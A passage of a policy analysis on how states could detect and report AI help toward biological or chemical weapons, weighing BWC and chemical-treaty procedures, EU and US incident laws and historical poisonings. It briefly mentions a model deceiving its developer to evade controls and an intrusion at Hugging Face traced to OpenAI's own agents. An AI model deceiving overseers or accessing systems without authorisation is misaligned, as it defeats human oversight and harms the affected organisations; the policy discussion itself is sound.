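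The criteria cause these problems when a case begins with a patient or an arrest, but not when the provider sees the conversation first. The incident is then the AI's help itself, and the provider can read it, so checking the first criterion takes a minute and the third applies immediately. A separate duty built on these criteria would therefore work best for the early warnings described above and worst for emergencies that have already begun.

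The paper's reasoning about intent is a good argument against its own first step, which is to determine whether AI was involved. Its appendix lists 27 factors that the team considered, and the team rejected intent because officials can rarely determine it when they first assess an incident, and because the IHR apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. AI involvement is just as hard to determine at that point. The team defends putting it first on the ground that every comparable framework requires a causal determination, but the IHR do not. They require State A to notify WHO of an illness that nobody can explain.

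### What a "suspected" level would change

The first criterion already carries confidence levels, so the repair is fairly small. Each level needs a consequence of its own:

| Confidence level | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Send an alert if the case involves a biological or chemical weapon |
| Probable or established | Continue to the third criterion and escalate |
| Undetermined | Keep the case open and set a date to look at it again |
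| Excluded | Discard |

The ricin case would have stayed open as "undetermined" or led to an alert, depending on what the police had found. A suspect's conversation with a chatbot about extracting toxins should count as a sign of AI involvement, but merely having a chatbot app on their phone should not.

In State A, this change would bring the first notice forward to about day 75. It would not bring the notice any earlier, because an assessor needs grounds for suspicion, but a request to the provider on day 24 could shorten the wait.

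Police may object to sending even an alert. In a case like the ricin plot, they may still be looking for accomplices, and a leaked notice could lead them to destroy their phones. Leaving out the suspect's name helps, but an accomplice might also notice that the chatbot had stopped answering certain questions. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post on crisis planning, proposes a sensible rule: secrecy should require a specific, identified risk, and someone should review the decision later. State A could then hold back its alert for, say, 14 days if it recorded what the alert would endanger, but it should not have that option while the model is still giving the same help to anyone who asks.

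### Two proposals for faster warnings

Jon Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, published by TIME in December 2025, starts from the problem that made the ricin classification fail. He expects the first signs of many AI emergencies to look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and people to learn "only later, if at all" that AI played a material role. He therefore wants the definition of an AI emergency to include events that officials only suspect AI caused, even while other explanations remain plausible, so that governments can respond without waiting for proof.

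Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, would put the system under the United Nations, with a named global coordinator, agreed triggers and a basic severity scale. Every country would have an AI emergency contact point available day and night. He thinks governments already have most of the legal tools and mainly need to agree on when to use them.

Truby's definition also sets a high severity threshold. The event must risk severe harm across borders and be too much for any single country to handle. Twelve patients in a port city would not qualify, nor would a plot the police had stopped. Truby requires less proof than Gomez and colleagues but much greater harm. For biological and chemical weapons, the best rule would combine his standard of proof with their willingness to act before anyone is hurt.

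Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* focuses mainly on speed. In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualised images an hour, including some of children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain and France investigated, and Brazil's chief prosecutor threatened legal action, but none of these governments could act for the others. The article proposes a standing network of national AI safety institutes, including China's counterpart, whose members would have to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border.

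The article also proposes notification agreements between major economies, which it compares to nuclear hotlines. If a regulator in one country identified a systemic harm, its counterparts elsewhere would be legally required to respond as far as their domestic powers allowed. The article argues that governments could bring these agreements into effect within months, without a new treaty body.

A deadline of 24 to 48 hours suits a case like Grok, in which everyone knew from the start which system was responsible. It helps State A less, because the duty depends on an AI harm and a state that has not yet linked the poisoning to a chatbot has no data to exchange. The harm must also have already crossed a border, so the rule would not cover the provider's early warning. The network would still be useful because its members could test models, which health ministries cannot do.

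During the Grok affair, the European Commission ordered X, the platform on which Grok runs, to preserve all its internal documents about the chatbot while the Commission examined whether the company was complying with the law. This is encouraging for the records hold because it shows that a regulator can order a large provider to keep its records before reaching any finding. But the order named one company and followed a public scandal, so it is much easier to justify than a hold after an unexplained illness.

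### What companies must already tell governments

Several laws require AI companies to report incidents to public authorities. Treaty drafters could reuse some of the wording, but much of what a treaty would need is missing from these laws.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What starts the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, to national authorities | A death, serious harm to health or another listed harm, with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents |
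| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories with the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | The company learns that its model played a part in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; 10 for a death |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
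| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | A safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |

Article 73 is the most helpful precedent. A provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, much as an airline regulator does under Annex 13. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause. European law therefore already treats suspicion as enough reason to report, as was needed in the ricin case. National authorities must then notify the European Commission immediately, so the article also places a duty on states, though only within the EU.

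The EU's high-risk rules apply to listed uses such as hiring or critical infrastructure, so they would not normally cover a general chatbot that answers questions about laboratory methods. The EU has also postponed these rules to December 2027 at the earliest. The code of practice does cover the large chatbots, but a company's deadline starts only when it learns that its model was involved. If State A were an EU member and its police contacted the company on day 75, the first report would be due on about day 85.

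California's law would probably not apply to State A's emergency, which has twelve patients. Gomez and colleagues point out that the law sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They also find that both the EU Act and the California law generally require a report only after harm has happened. The only clear exception they found is when a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, which would not cover a model that helped a person towards a weapon. So in the version of the story where the provider notices the man a month early, neither law would oblige it to tell anyone.

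The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) argues that the California and New York measures suit ongoing oversight but offer nothing for a crisis. This is a little unfair to California, whose 24-hour rule is meant for emergencies. The criticism is stronger when applied across borders. Neither law requires authorities to pass the reports they receive to foreign governments, and the EU's rules require reporting only to its own institutions. People could be dying in State A without its government being told anything.

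### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to a reporting duty between states is an agreement that the United States and China announced in September 2026. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council called them "AI incidents". The two countries also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

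By mid-November the two governments were still building the channel. In a speech that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents, but accounts of its scope differ. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he referred to serious incidents involving AI in general. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites the official text of the speech and describes a narrower scope, in which each country would notify the other of serious incidents linked to its own models.

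The difference would matter if, for example, State A were China and the chatbot were American. Under the narrower version, the United States would have to warn China if the provider saw its chatbot helping the man towards a weapon, which is the early warning that a separate duty is meant to provide. But China would not have to tell the United States about the conversations on his laptop, because the model is not Chinese. Under the broader version, both countries would have to report what they found.

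Neither government has settled these points in public. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a Straits Times article written before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet on 18 and 19 November, quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. The article lists AI-assisted biological weapons among the risks that worry both countries. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

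The September announcement also does not say that the United States or China has a duty to use the hotline, which only gives each the means to warn the other. The hotline serves only those two countries, so if State A is Kenya or Brazil, neither has to warn State A.

### What a duty between states could say

No existing rule requires states in general to tell one another about AI involvement in a biological or chemical emergency. The 1986 nuclear convention shows that a notification duty can be short. The duty described below is built from the proposals and laws above, and no government has put it forward.

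- **Trigger:** a government has credible evidence that a model gave someone real help towards a biological or chemical weapon, even if nobody is ill, or it suspects AI involvement in an emergency that has already begun.
- **Deadline:** 48 hours after the government, rather than the company, has the evidence.
- **Content:** the model and version, the kind of AI involvement, the confidence level, and whether the model still gives the same help. The notice leaves out names and methods.
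- **Recipients:** the state where the user seems to be, the provider's home state, and other participating states where people use the model. The sender may leave out a government that it suspects of involvement.
- **Correction:** within 60 days the sender confirms, changes or withdraws the notice, and tells everyone who received it.

The correction rule is for false alarms. Without it, a mistaken suspicion would stay in other governments' files, and those governments might keep treating an innocent company or user as dangerous.

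Under this design, two states can report on the same event, and their reports may conflict. Two-track reporting largely avoids this problem. Suppose the provider finds the man's conversations only after the outbreak begins. On day 4, State A tells WHO about an unexplained illness that could be an infection. On day 5, State B notifies State A that a chatbot probably helped someone in the same city make a poison. If both reports leaked, patients' families would read that one government suspected an infection and the other a poisoning.

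Both governments could be reporting honestly, since they have different evidence. The conflict is also useful in this example, because if State B is right, doctors should be testing for a poison, and State A's ministry needs to know that the same day. The duty should therefore require the sender to pass anything that might change treatment directly to the affected state's health ministry, which would decide whether to update its alert. A shared reference number would show officials that the two reports concern the same event.

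A real dispute is harder to resolve. State A might report AI involvement as "established" while State B, with a large company to protect, reports it as "excluded". *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that governments use a technical channel, set up in advance, to exchange limited evidence before anyone makes a public accusation. That would clear up honest misunderstandings, but it would not help much if State B refused to hand over the provider's records. The notification duty gives State A no way to compel their disclosure.

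States would also have to decide which institutions should handle the reports. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) studied how earlier crises led to new international rules and found that this works best when governments can use institutions, expertise and monitoring systems they already have. That finding counts against creating a new AI agency. It fits better with sending reports through AI safety institutes and police contact points, which already exist, although many countries have no such institute and would need someone else to read the reports.

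According to the same study, lasting rules more often follow a disaster than anticipate one, as the nuclear convention followed Chernobyl. Chatham House therefore recommends preparing commitments in advance that states can adopt quickly in an emergency, and gives AI-enabled biological weapons as an example. A prepared text would help governments respond to the second such attack, but during the first, State B's officials would still have to decide for themselves whether to report.

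## The case for raising AI questions in Biological Weapons Convention consultations

States can consult each other under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) without a new treaty, whereas they would probably need years to negotiate a new duty to report AI involvement.

The legal argument for raising AI questions in the convention's consultations is strong. Article I bans biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". At their 2006 review of the treaty, the members confirmed that the ban covers anything "naturally or artificially created or altered" and applies to developments in every relevant field of science. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints that declaration. A toxin that an AI model designed for a weapon is therefore just as illegal as one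 that a chemist designed, and the ban applies even without an agreed definition of AI.

A state can also ask its question early, because Article V covers "any problems which may arise" in applying the treaty and sets no standard of proof. State A could raise the chatbot conversations on day 75, when AI involvement is only "suspected" and the flow chart by Gomez and colleagues would discard the case.

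This route would also keep AI claims away from health officials, easing the concern about WHO's neutrality that critics raised in the IHR negotiations. Diplomats would argue about the chatbot under Article V while the health ministry kept working with WHO. The BWC's members made the same distinction in 2006, when they noted that WHO and its animal and plant counterparts deal only with the health side of an outbreak.

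### From a private question to a formal meeting

A consultation under Article V can be a private conversation. State A can simply ask State B what the provider's records show. If that fails, any member can demand a formal consultative meeting, which all members may attend. The review conference of 1986 created this right, and the next one, in 1991, set the timetable:

1. The requesting state writes to the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. These are Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They must inform all the other members immediately.
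2. Within 30 days, the depositaries hold an informal meeting of interested states to arrange the formal one.
3. The formal meeting opens within 60 days of the request.

The accused state can't veto the meeting, and nobody votes on whether to hold it. If State A made its request on day 75, the meeting would have to open by day 135.

The meeting has little power. It can discuss the problem, suggest ways to clarify it with help from technical experts, and start other procedures at the United Nations, but it can't send inspectors into a country, order a government to hand over a company's records, or punish anyone. It follows the review conferences' decision rule, which aims for general agreement but allows a vote. In practice, the members settle matters of substance by consensus, so an accused state can block any finding against it.

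The members have also promised each other a "specific, timely response" to concerns, but only concerns about an alleged breach of the treaty, and they set no deadline. If State A only asks for help with the provider's records, State B has a general duty to cooperate but has not promised a prompt answer. State A would have to accuse State B of breaking the treaty for that promise to apply.

### Complaints to the Security Council and requests for help

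Under Article VI, a state that finds another member in breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, and should include all the evidence it has. If the Council opens an investigation, every member must cooperate. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation. Most companies with leading AI models are based in the United States or China, so an investigation of the AI provider's home state would often need that state's consent.

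Under Article VII, members must provide or support assistance to a state that asks for it if the Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has exposed that state to danger. A veto can block this decision too. The 2006 declaration softened the rule by saying that members could send emergency help while the Council was still deliberating, and by recording their willingness, "where appropriate", to help after an attack by someone other than a member state.

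This second point matters a good deal to State A, because it could ask for doctors or antidotes without knowing whether anyone had sent the attacker or whether AI was involved. In 2006 the members noted with satisfaction that no state had ever used Article VII, and none is known to have used it since.

### Cuba's complaint about a crop pest

States have held a formal consultative meeting only twice. The first concerned an insect.

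On 21 October 1996, the crew of a Cuban airliner saw a crop-spraying plane operated by the US State Department release what looked like a mist over the province of Matanzas. In December, Cuba found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, in the same province. It suspected that the plane had dropped the insects and asked Washington for an explanation. The United States replied in February that the pilot had released smoke so that the airliner could see him.

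Cuba asked for a formal meeting on 30 June 1997, and members met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August, chaired by the British ambassador Ian Soutar. They heard both sides, could not settle the question, and invited governments to send their views. On 15 December, Soutar and his deputies reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

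A dispute about AI could easily take the same form. Both governments accepted that the plane had released something but disagreed about what it was. State A and State B might likewise accept that the man had talked to a chatbot but disagree about whether it had helped him. Unlike insects, a copy of digital records made on day 24 can still settle an argument a year later. But Article V includes no records hold, so it doesn't require anyone to make that copy.

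### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

On 6 March 2022, ten days after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia publicly claimed that the United States had supported a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied it, explaining that the laboratories did public health work and that American money had helped make them safer.

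Russia requested a formal meeting on 29 June. It opened on 26 August with procedural business, and the member states debated the substance from 5 to 9 September. Their final report recorded no consensus. On 24 October Russia became the first state to lodge a complaint under Article VI, and proposed that the Security Council's members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

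The table shows the number of days in both cases. Russia's allegation concerned a programme rather than a single incident, so the count for that case starts with the first public claim.

| Step | Cuba's complaint | Russia's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged event or first public claim | 21 October 1996 (day 0) | 6 March 2022 (day 0) |
| Request for a formal meeting | 30 June 1997 (day 252) | 29 June 2022 (day 115) |
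| Meeting opens | 25 August 1997 (day 308) | 26 August 2022 (day 173) |
| Meeting ends | 27 August 1997 (day 310) | 9 September 2022 (day 187) |
| Complaint to the Security Council | None | 24 October 2022 (day 232) |
| Outcome | Inconclusive report, 15 December 1997 (day 420) | Council rejects an investigation, 2 November 2022 (day 241) |

Both meetings opened just inside the limit, 56 and 58 days after the requests. Cuba's case was slow mainly because Cuba waited more than eight months to ask for a meeting. A state could move faster by asking sooner.

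Both meetings then failed to produce a finding that both sides accepted. These two cases reveal little about how cooperative governments would behave, because the sample is small and the accuser and the accused were already bitter opponents in both. But cooperative governments seldom need a formal meeting because they can talk privately instead, so formal meetings are left with the disputes that consensus is least likely to settle.

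Russia's complaint also shows the drawback of a procedure that has no standard of proof. Any government could claim that a rival's AI model had designed an outbreak, and the depositaries would have to arrange a meeting about it within 60 days. State A can use the low threshold to raise an honest suspicion early, but another government can use it just as easily to spread propaganda.

### An attacker who works for nobody

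Article V is meant for problems between states about the treaty, and the man in State A appears to have acted alone. State A could still call his case a problem in "the application of" the treaty, but it would struggle to identify anything that State B had done wrong.

Two articles come closest to covering help from an AI. Under Article III, a member must not transfer biological weapons, or the agents and equipment for them, to "any recipient whatsoever". On an ordinary reading, a chatbot's explanation of a laboratory method is not a weapon, an agent or equipment. The article also forbids helping to make such weapons, but that part covers only help given to states, groups of states and international organisations.

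Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory. The man worked in a rented unit in State A, so this duty falls first on State A. If State A called a formal meeting, other delegations might reasonably ask why its police had not noticed him.

State A does have one useful argument. In 2006 the members called on each other to extend their laws, where their constitutions allow it, to the actions of their nationals, including "legal persons" such as companies, anywhere in the world. In a consultation, State A could fairly ask whether State B had done this, and whether its law would reach a provider whose product had helped a poisoner abroad. The answer would concern State B's legislation, though, and would not establish what the chatbot told the man.

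The Convention fits the case better if a government was behind the attack. If the man had worked for State D's army, and State D's officials had used a model to choose the toxin, State D would have broken Article I. The use of the model would be one piece of evidence in an ordinary complaint about a weapons programme, which Articles V and VI exist to handle.

### When the poison is a nerve agent

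Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, fall under both the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nerve agents, industrial chemicals and most other poisons fall only under the chemical treaty. On day 3, with the cause unknown, State A can't say which treaty applies.

The chemical treaty has a permanent organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and much shorter deadlines. Article IX of the treaty covers requests for clarification, and Article X covers requests for help. The Executive Council in the table consists of 41 member governments.

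| Procedure | Deadline |
|---|---|
| One state asks another for clarification | Reply within 10 days |
| A state asks through the Executive Council | The Council forwards the request within 24 hours; the other state replies within 10 days |
| Doubts remain after the request to the Council | After 60 days, the asking state may request a special session of all members |
| A state asks for help after an attack | The OPCW alerts states that have offered emergency aid within 12 hours and opens an investigation within 24 |
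| The investigators report | Within 72 hours, with extensions of up to 72 hours at a time |
| The Council decides on further help | It meets within 24 hours of the report and decides by simple majority within another 24 |

If no stage is extended, the Council would decide on a request for help within six days. The decision doesn't require consensus, and no government can veto it. The OPCW's head can also send emergency aid before the vote if there is sufficient proof of victims and the need is urgent.

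The chemical treaty's wording also suits AI better. Its members must not help "anyone" make chemical weapons, and must forbid companies on their territory from doing so. State A could therefore ask State B directly whether a provider there had helped a poisoner. If it asked on day 75, it could expect a reply by day 85. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot's answer counts as help from the company that runs it.

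A state can meet a deadline without giving a useful reply. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within the ten-day deadline, but it denied responsibility and asked some of those states questions of its own.

Using the BWC for AI questions would therefore leave a gap for chemical cases. State A could use only the BWC for an infection, but for ricin it could choose either treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention would usually be quicker.

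### Companies and their records

Only governments are members of either treaty, so a provider has no seat of its own. Other bodies can attend some BWC meetings without a vote, as non-governmental organisations and research institutes regularly do. State B could include one of the provider's engineers in its delegation, but the engineer would then be speaking for State B. If State B wanted to protect the provider, nobody else at the meeting could check what the engineer told them.

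A formal meeting is also a bad place to examine the best evidence, the chat log. All of the BWC's nearly 190 members may attend, and giving the log to every delegation could spread a dangerous method further than the man could. State B could offer a summary, but State A couldn't check it against the log. A small group of technical experts from a few agreed countries could read the full record in private. The meeting may suggest such a group if nobody objects.

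### The Working Group's draft

The members know that the treaty's procedures are weak. In 2022 they set up a Working Group to strengthen them, and it is supposed to finish by the end of 2026. In December 2025 the group closed a session without adopting its final report, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025), one of Richard Guthrie's reports on the meetings.

Guthrie's account of the next summer's talks, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), is more hopeful. When that session ended on 21 August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally. But they agreed to each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole draft, so if it fails, no state has to keep to what it accepted. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA)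 page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. A review conference in 2027 would then have to adopt the results.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) is an early full text from October 2025. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* lists more than a dozen versions that the Chair has issued since then, the latest on 27 August 2026, so some of the wording has changed.

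The science measures in the October text encourage states to watch "emerging and converging technologies" but do not mention AI by name. The delegates clearly have AI in mind. The Chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by talking about viruses never seen in nature that scientists had designed with AI. He warned that the technology's capabilities could get ahead of governments' understanding of it.

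The October text doesn't change the procedure for consultations and recalls Article V only in a preamble. It would create a working group on compliance and verification, which would consider, among many other things, ways to look into alleged breaches "rapidly and credibly". The group would normally report to the review conference after next, which Meyer expects in 2032. He has urged delegates to find ways for the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect at once. Those early decisions are unlikely to cover investigation, since the United States was still raising questions in August about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

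The draft is more practical on assistance. It includes a voluntary template for the information a state would send the Security Council with an Article VII request, and a database of help that members can offer, such as mobile laboratories and response teams. State A could use both in its first week. The draft would also increase the treaty's permanent staff from four to at least seven.

The science advisory mechanism would have two standing bodies. Every member could nominate one expert to a large Review Group, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would turn the group's reviews into findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions. All would adopt reports by consensus but include minority views, and none could make policy.

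Several disputes remain:

- Some delegations want to delete the words "by consensus" from the rule on how review conferences choose the mechanism's broad themes. If the words stay, a single government could keep AI off the list. Deleting them may change little, because review conferences normally work by consensus anyway.
- Members disagree about how much the annual meetings should direct the new bodies. If only a review conference could give instructions, a question about a new AI model might have to wait up to five years.
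- Importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences, and exporting countries want to keep control of them. Guthrie considers this probably the hardest dispute of all. It has nothing to do with AI, but it could still sink the whole package.
- Delegates haven't settled how to balance the expert bodies by region and gender. In an automatic transcript of the last August meeting, published by the United Nations, a Ugandan delegate objects that a country with so many outbreaks could be missing from the discussion of them.

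At the same meeting Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 review conference, warned that without agreement in December the process "risks imploding". Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder about instead strengthening the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war. That would address both kinds of weapon in one treaty, but a ban on use in war does not cover a lone poisoner in peacetime.

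### Studying AI and investigating an attack

Even if the science mechanism survives, it won't be a place to consult about a particular emergency. Its experts would ask general questions, such as whether current models can help someone design a toxin, which they can answer from published research and tests without establishing anyone's guilt. State A needs to know whether a specific chatbot helped a specific man, and that requires police evidence and a company's private records.

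The chemical weapons body already separates the technical study of AI from political considerations. Its expert group published a full study, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. A presentation the following month, OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains that the group worked "from a purely scientific and technical perspective" and left political considerations to the organisation's head and the member states.

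There is a good case for giving the BWC something similar soon. In *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Cassidy Nelson asks the members to make AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first theme when they create it. She points out that companies update their models within weeks, while diplomatic cycles take years. Delegations that had already discussed what models can do would be better prepared for a consultation about an attack, and harder to mislead.

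A temporary group could also help with a real case if the question were narrow enough. State A would ask whether chatbots of that generation can usefully explain a certain kind of laboratory step, rather than whether State B's provider was to blame. State A's own investigators would then apply the answer to the case.

Speed would be a problem. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 delegates agreed on 60 days' notice for convening a new temporary group, which its members could shorten. They chose this over an earlier proposal for an "emergency meeting" to avoid an argument about what counts as an emergency. Under the October draft, the members would also have to approve each new group by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before the deadline. State B could therefore block the question by sending a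 letter of objection.

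## How long it takes to establish that AI was involved

State A can report only what its investigators have found, whichever channel it uses. In the invented case, they open the suspect's laptop on day 75. Real investigators have sometimes been much faster or much slower, depending mainly on who held the evidence and whether anyone knew to ask for it.

### Five steps and who controls them

An AI finding comes at the end of five steps, and no single authority controls all of them.

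| Step | Who controls it | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | Hospitals and public health laboratories, sometimes with a military laboratory | Samples from patients |
| Decide whether the cause was natural, accidental or deliberate | Health investigators at first, then police | A pattern among the patients, or physical evidence such as a letter |
| Find the person or the source | Police and intelligence agencies | Usually, a sign that somebody was responsible |
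| Obtain devices and provider records | Police, courts, the provider and its home government | A name, an account or a device |
| Judge whether the AI contributed | Police, with AI specialists and a biologist or chemist | The conversations or files, and a reconstruction of what the person did |

State A's health ministry runs the first step and part of the second. After that, the ministry depends on the police, who in turn depend on a company and perhaps a foreign government.

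The police may also arrive late. *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement* (Butler, Cohen and colleagues, 2002), a paper by staff of the CDC and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), distinguishes overt attacks from covert ones. In an overt attack, the attacker claims responsibility or the crime is obvious, as when a cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The police then lead from the start. In a covert attack, as in State A's case, the first sign is sick people. Health officials lead, and they may not call the police for some time because nothing yet looks like a crime.

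Much of the work can be done at the same time. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, FBI agents and epidemiologists jointly interviewed some patients. People answered fewer rounds of questions, and each interviewer could notice clues that the other might miss. Separate interviews can also produce conflicting statements, which Butler and colleagues warn may be inadmissible in court. In State A, police could use the 51 days between seizing the laptop and unlocking it to ask the main providers whether the man had an account.

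Requests for provider records are harder to make earlier, because police normally need a name or an account first. Once a laboratory had identified a rare poison, a provider could search conversations its safety systems had flagged for anyone who had asked about it, which might give police a lead before they had a suspect. The list might be manageable for ricin, but a search for salmonella would return thousands of students, cooks and worried parents. Courts would also have to decide whether police may have a provider search everybody's conversations to find one person.

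### Three poisonings and how long they took to trace

None of the three cases below involved AI. They show how much longer it can take to establish the cause of an emergency than to make the health finding. Day 0 is the day health officials, a hospital or the police first encountered the emergency.

| | Oregon salmonella, 1984 | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Salisbury nerve agent, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
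| Day 0 | 17 September 1984 | 2 October 2001 | 4 March 2018 |
| Agent identified | About 21 September (day 4) | 4 October (day 2) | 7 March, as a nerve agent (day 3); 12 March, as Novichok (day 8) |
| Strong evidence of a deliberate act | About a year later | 12 October (day 10) | 7 March (day 3) |
| Source or suspects identified | October 1985 (days 379 to 409) | 2007 (more than five years) | 5 September 2018, for the first two suspects (day 185) |
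| Outcome | Indictments in March 1986 and two convictions | Suspect died in July 2008; case closed 19 February 2010 (day 3,062) | Three men charged, the third in September 2021, but none tried |

The Oregon outbreak is the most similar of the three to State A's. CDC's *Case Study III*, a training exercise based on it, describes how people in The Dalles, a town of about 10,500, began reporting stomach illness after eating at two local restaurants. Within the week, a laboratory had found *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, in samples from about 15 of them. In the end, 751 people became ill.

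Local, state and federal health investigators spent more than six weeks in the field. They linked the illness to salad bars but could not find a single contaminated food that explained it. Residents told them about suspicious behaviour by restaurant employees and by members of a nearby religious commune, and a few of the allegations were very specific. The investigators asked restaurant managers about disgruntled staff but learned nothing useful. They concluded that they could neither prove nor rule out a deliberate act.

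Investigators found the explanation a year later, while looking into wiretapping and immigration fraud at the commune, and might never have found it otherwise. Informants said that members had contaminated the salad bars to influence a local election. In October 1985 the director of the state health laboratory went to the commune with the FBI and found a vial of the same strain.

In the anthrax case, investigators recognised the crime quickly and then took years to trace it. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) describes the first patient, a photo editor in Florida who was admitted to hospital on 2 October. The state laboratory confirmed anthrax two days later. Samples collected on 5 October showed spores on his computer keyboard and in his mailbox at work. On 12 October the FBI recovered a contaminated letter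 to the television presenter Tom Brokaw.

Finding the sender of the anthrax letters took years. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators considered more than 1,000 possible suspects, interviewed over 10,000 witnesses and worked more than 600,000 hours. Scientists had to develop and validate genetic tests before investigators could match the spores to a particular laboratory stock. In 2007 they traced the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, an army researcher. He died before prosecutors could charge him. The government closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he was solely responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*.

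The argument continued after that. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence and concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores had come from. The FBI and the US Justice Department published a reply, which the department's *Amerithrax Documents* page dates to 15 February 2011.

The investigators had also suspected the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same army institute. The FBI's interest in him became widely known in August 2002. The genetic evidence later cleared him, because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. A government that names a chatbot too early could do similar damage to a company or one of its users.

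Police in Salisbury found the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter unconscious on 4 March 2018, and three days later announced that someone had targeted them with a nerve agent. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that it was a Novichok, a type developed in the Soviet Union, and that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. Prosecutors charged two Russian men that September and authorised charges against a third three years later. Russia denies involvement. Identifying the poison narrowed the list of suspects because very few laboratories can make a Novichok, but it would not help investigators work out which chatbot an attacker might have used.

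Laboratories can now compare whole genomes in days, so investigators would probably trace the 2001 anthrax letters much faster today. But people investigating AI involvement are in much the same position as the anthrax team was then, because some of their questions still have no reliable test.

### Four cases in which AI use came out afterwards

None of the next four cases was a biological or chemical attack. Two were bombings and two involved unauthorised access to computer systems.

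| Case | Date of the event | When AI involvement became known | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas vehicle explosion | 1 January 2025 | Police disclosed on 7 January that the driver had used ChatGPT | 6 days |
| Palm Springs clinic bombing | 17 May 2025 | US officials disclosed on 4 June that the bomber had used a chatbot | 18 days |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July 2026; disclosed on 16 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start, 4 from disclosure |
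| Access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June 2026 | The Australian government was told on 10 September | 84 days |

The two bombings show how quickly police can find chatbot use when the earlier steps are easy. Both attackers died at the scene and police soon knew who they were, so nobody had to identify a germ, rule out a natural cause or hunt for a suspect. If State A's police had needed the same 6 to 18 days after their arrest on day 24, they would have found the conversations between days 30 and 42. The locked laptop delayed them by at least another month. Police may have known about the chatbots before they told the public, so the real delays could be shorter than those in the table.

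Neither disclosure established how much the chatbot had helped. After Las Vegas, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the driver information already on the internet, along with warnings. Even if that is true, he may have used the answers. Under the threshold proposed earlier, AI involvement can count even if he could have found the same facts elsewhere.

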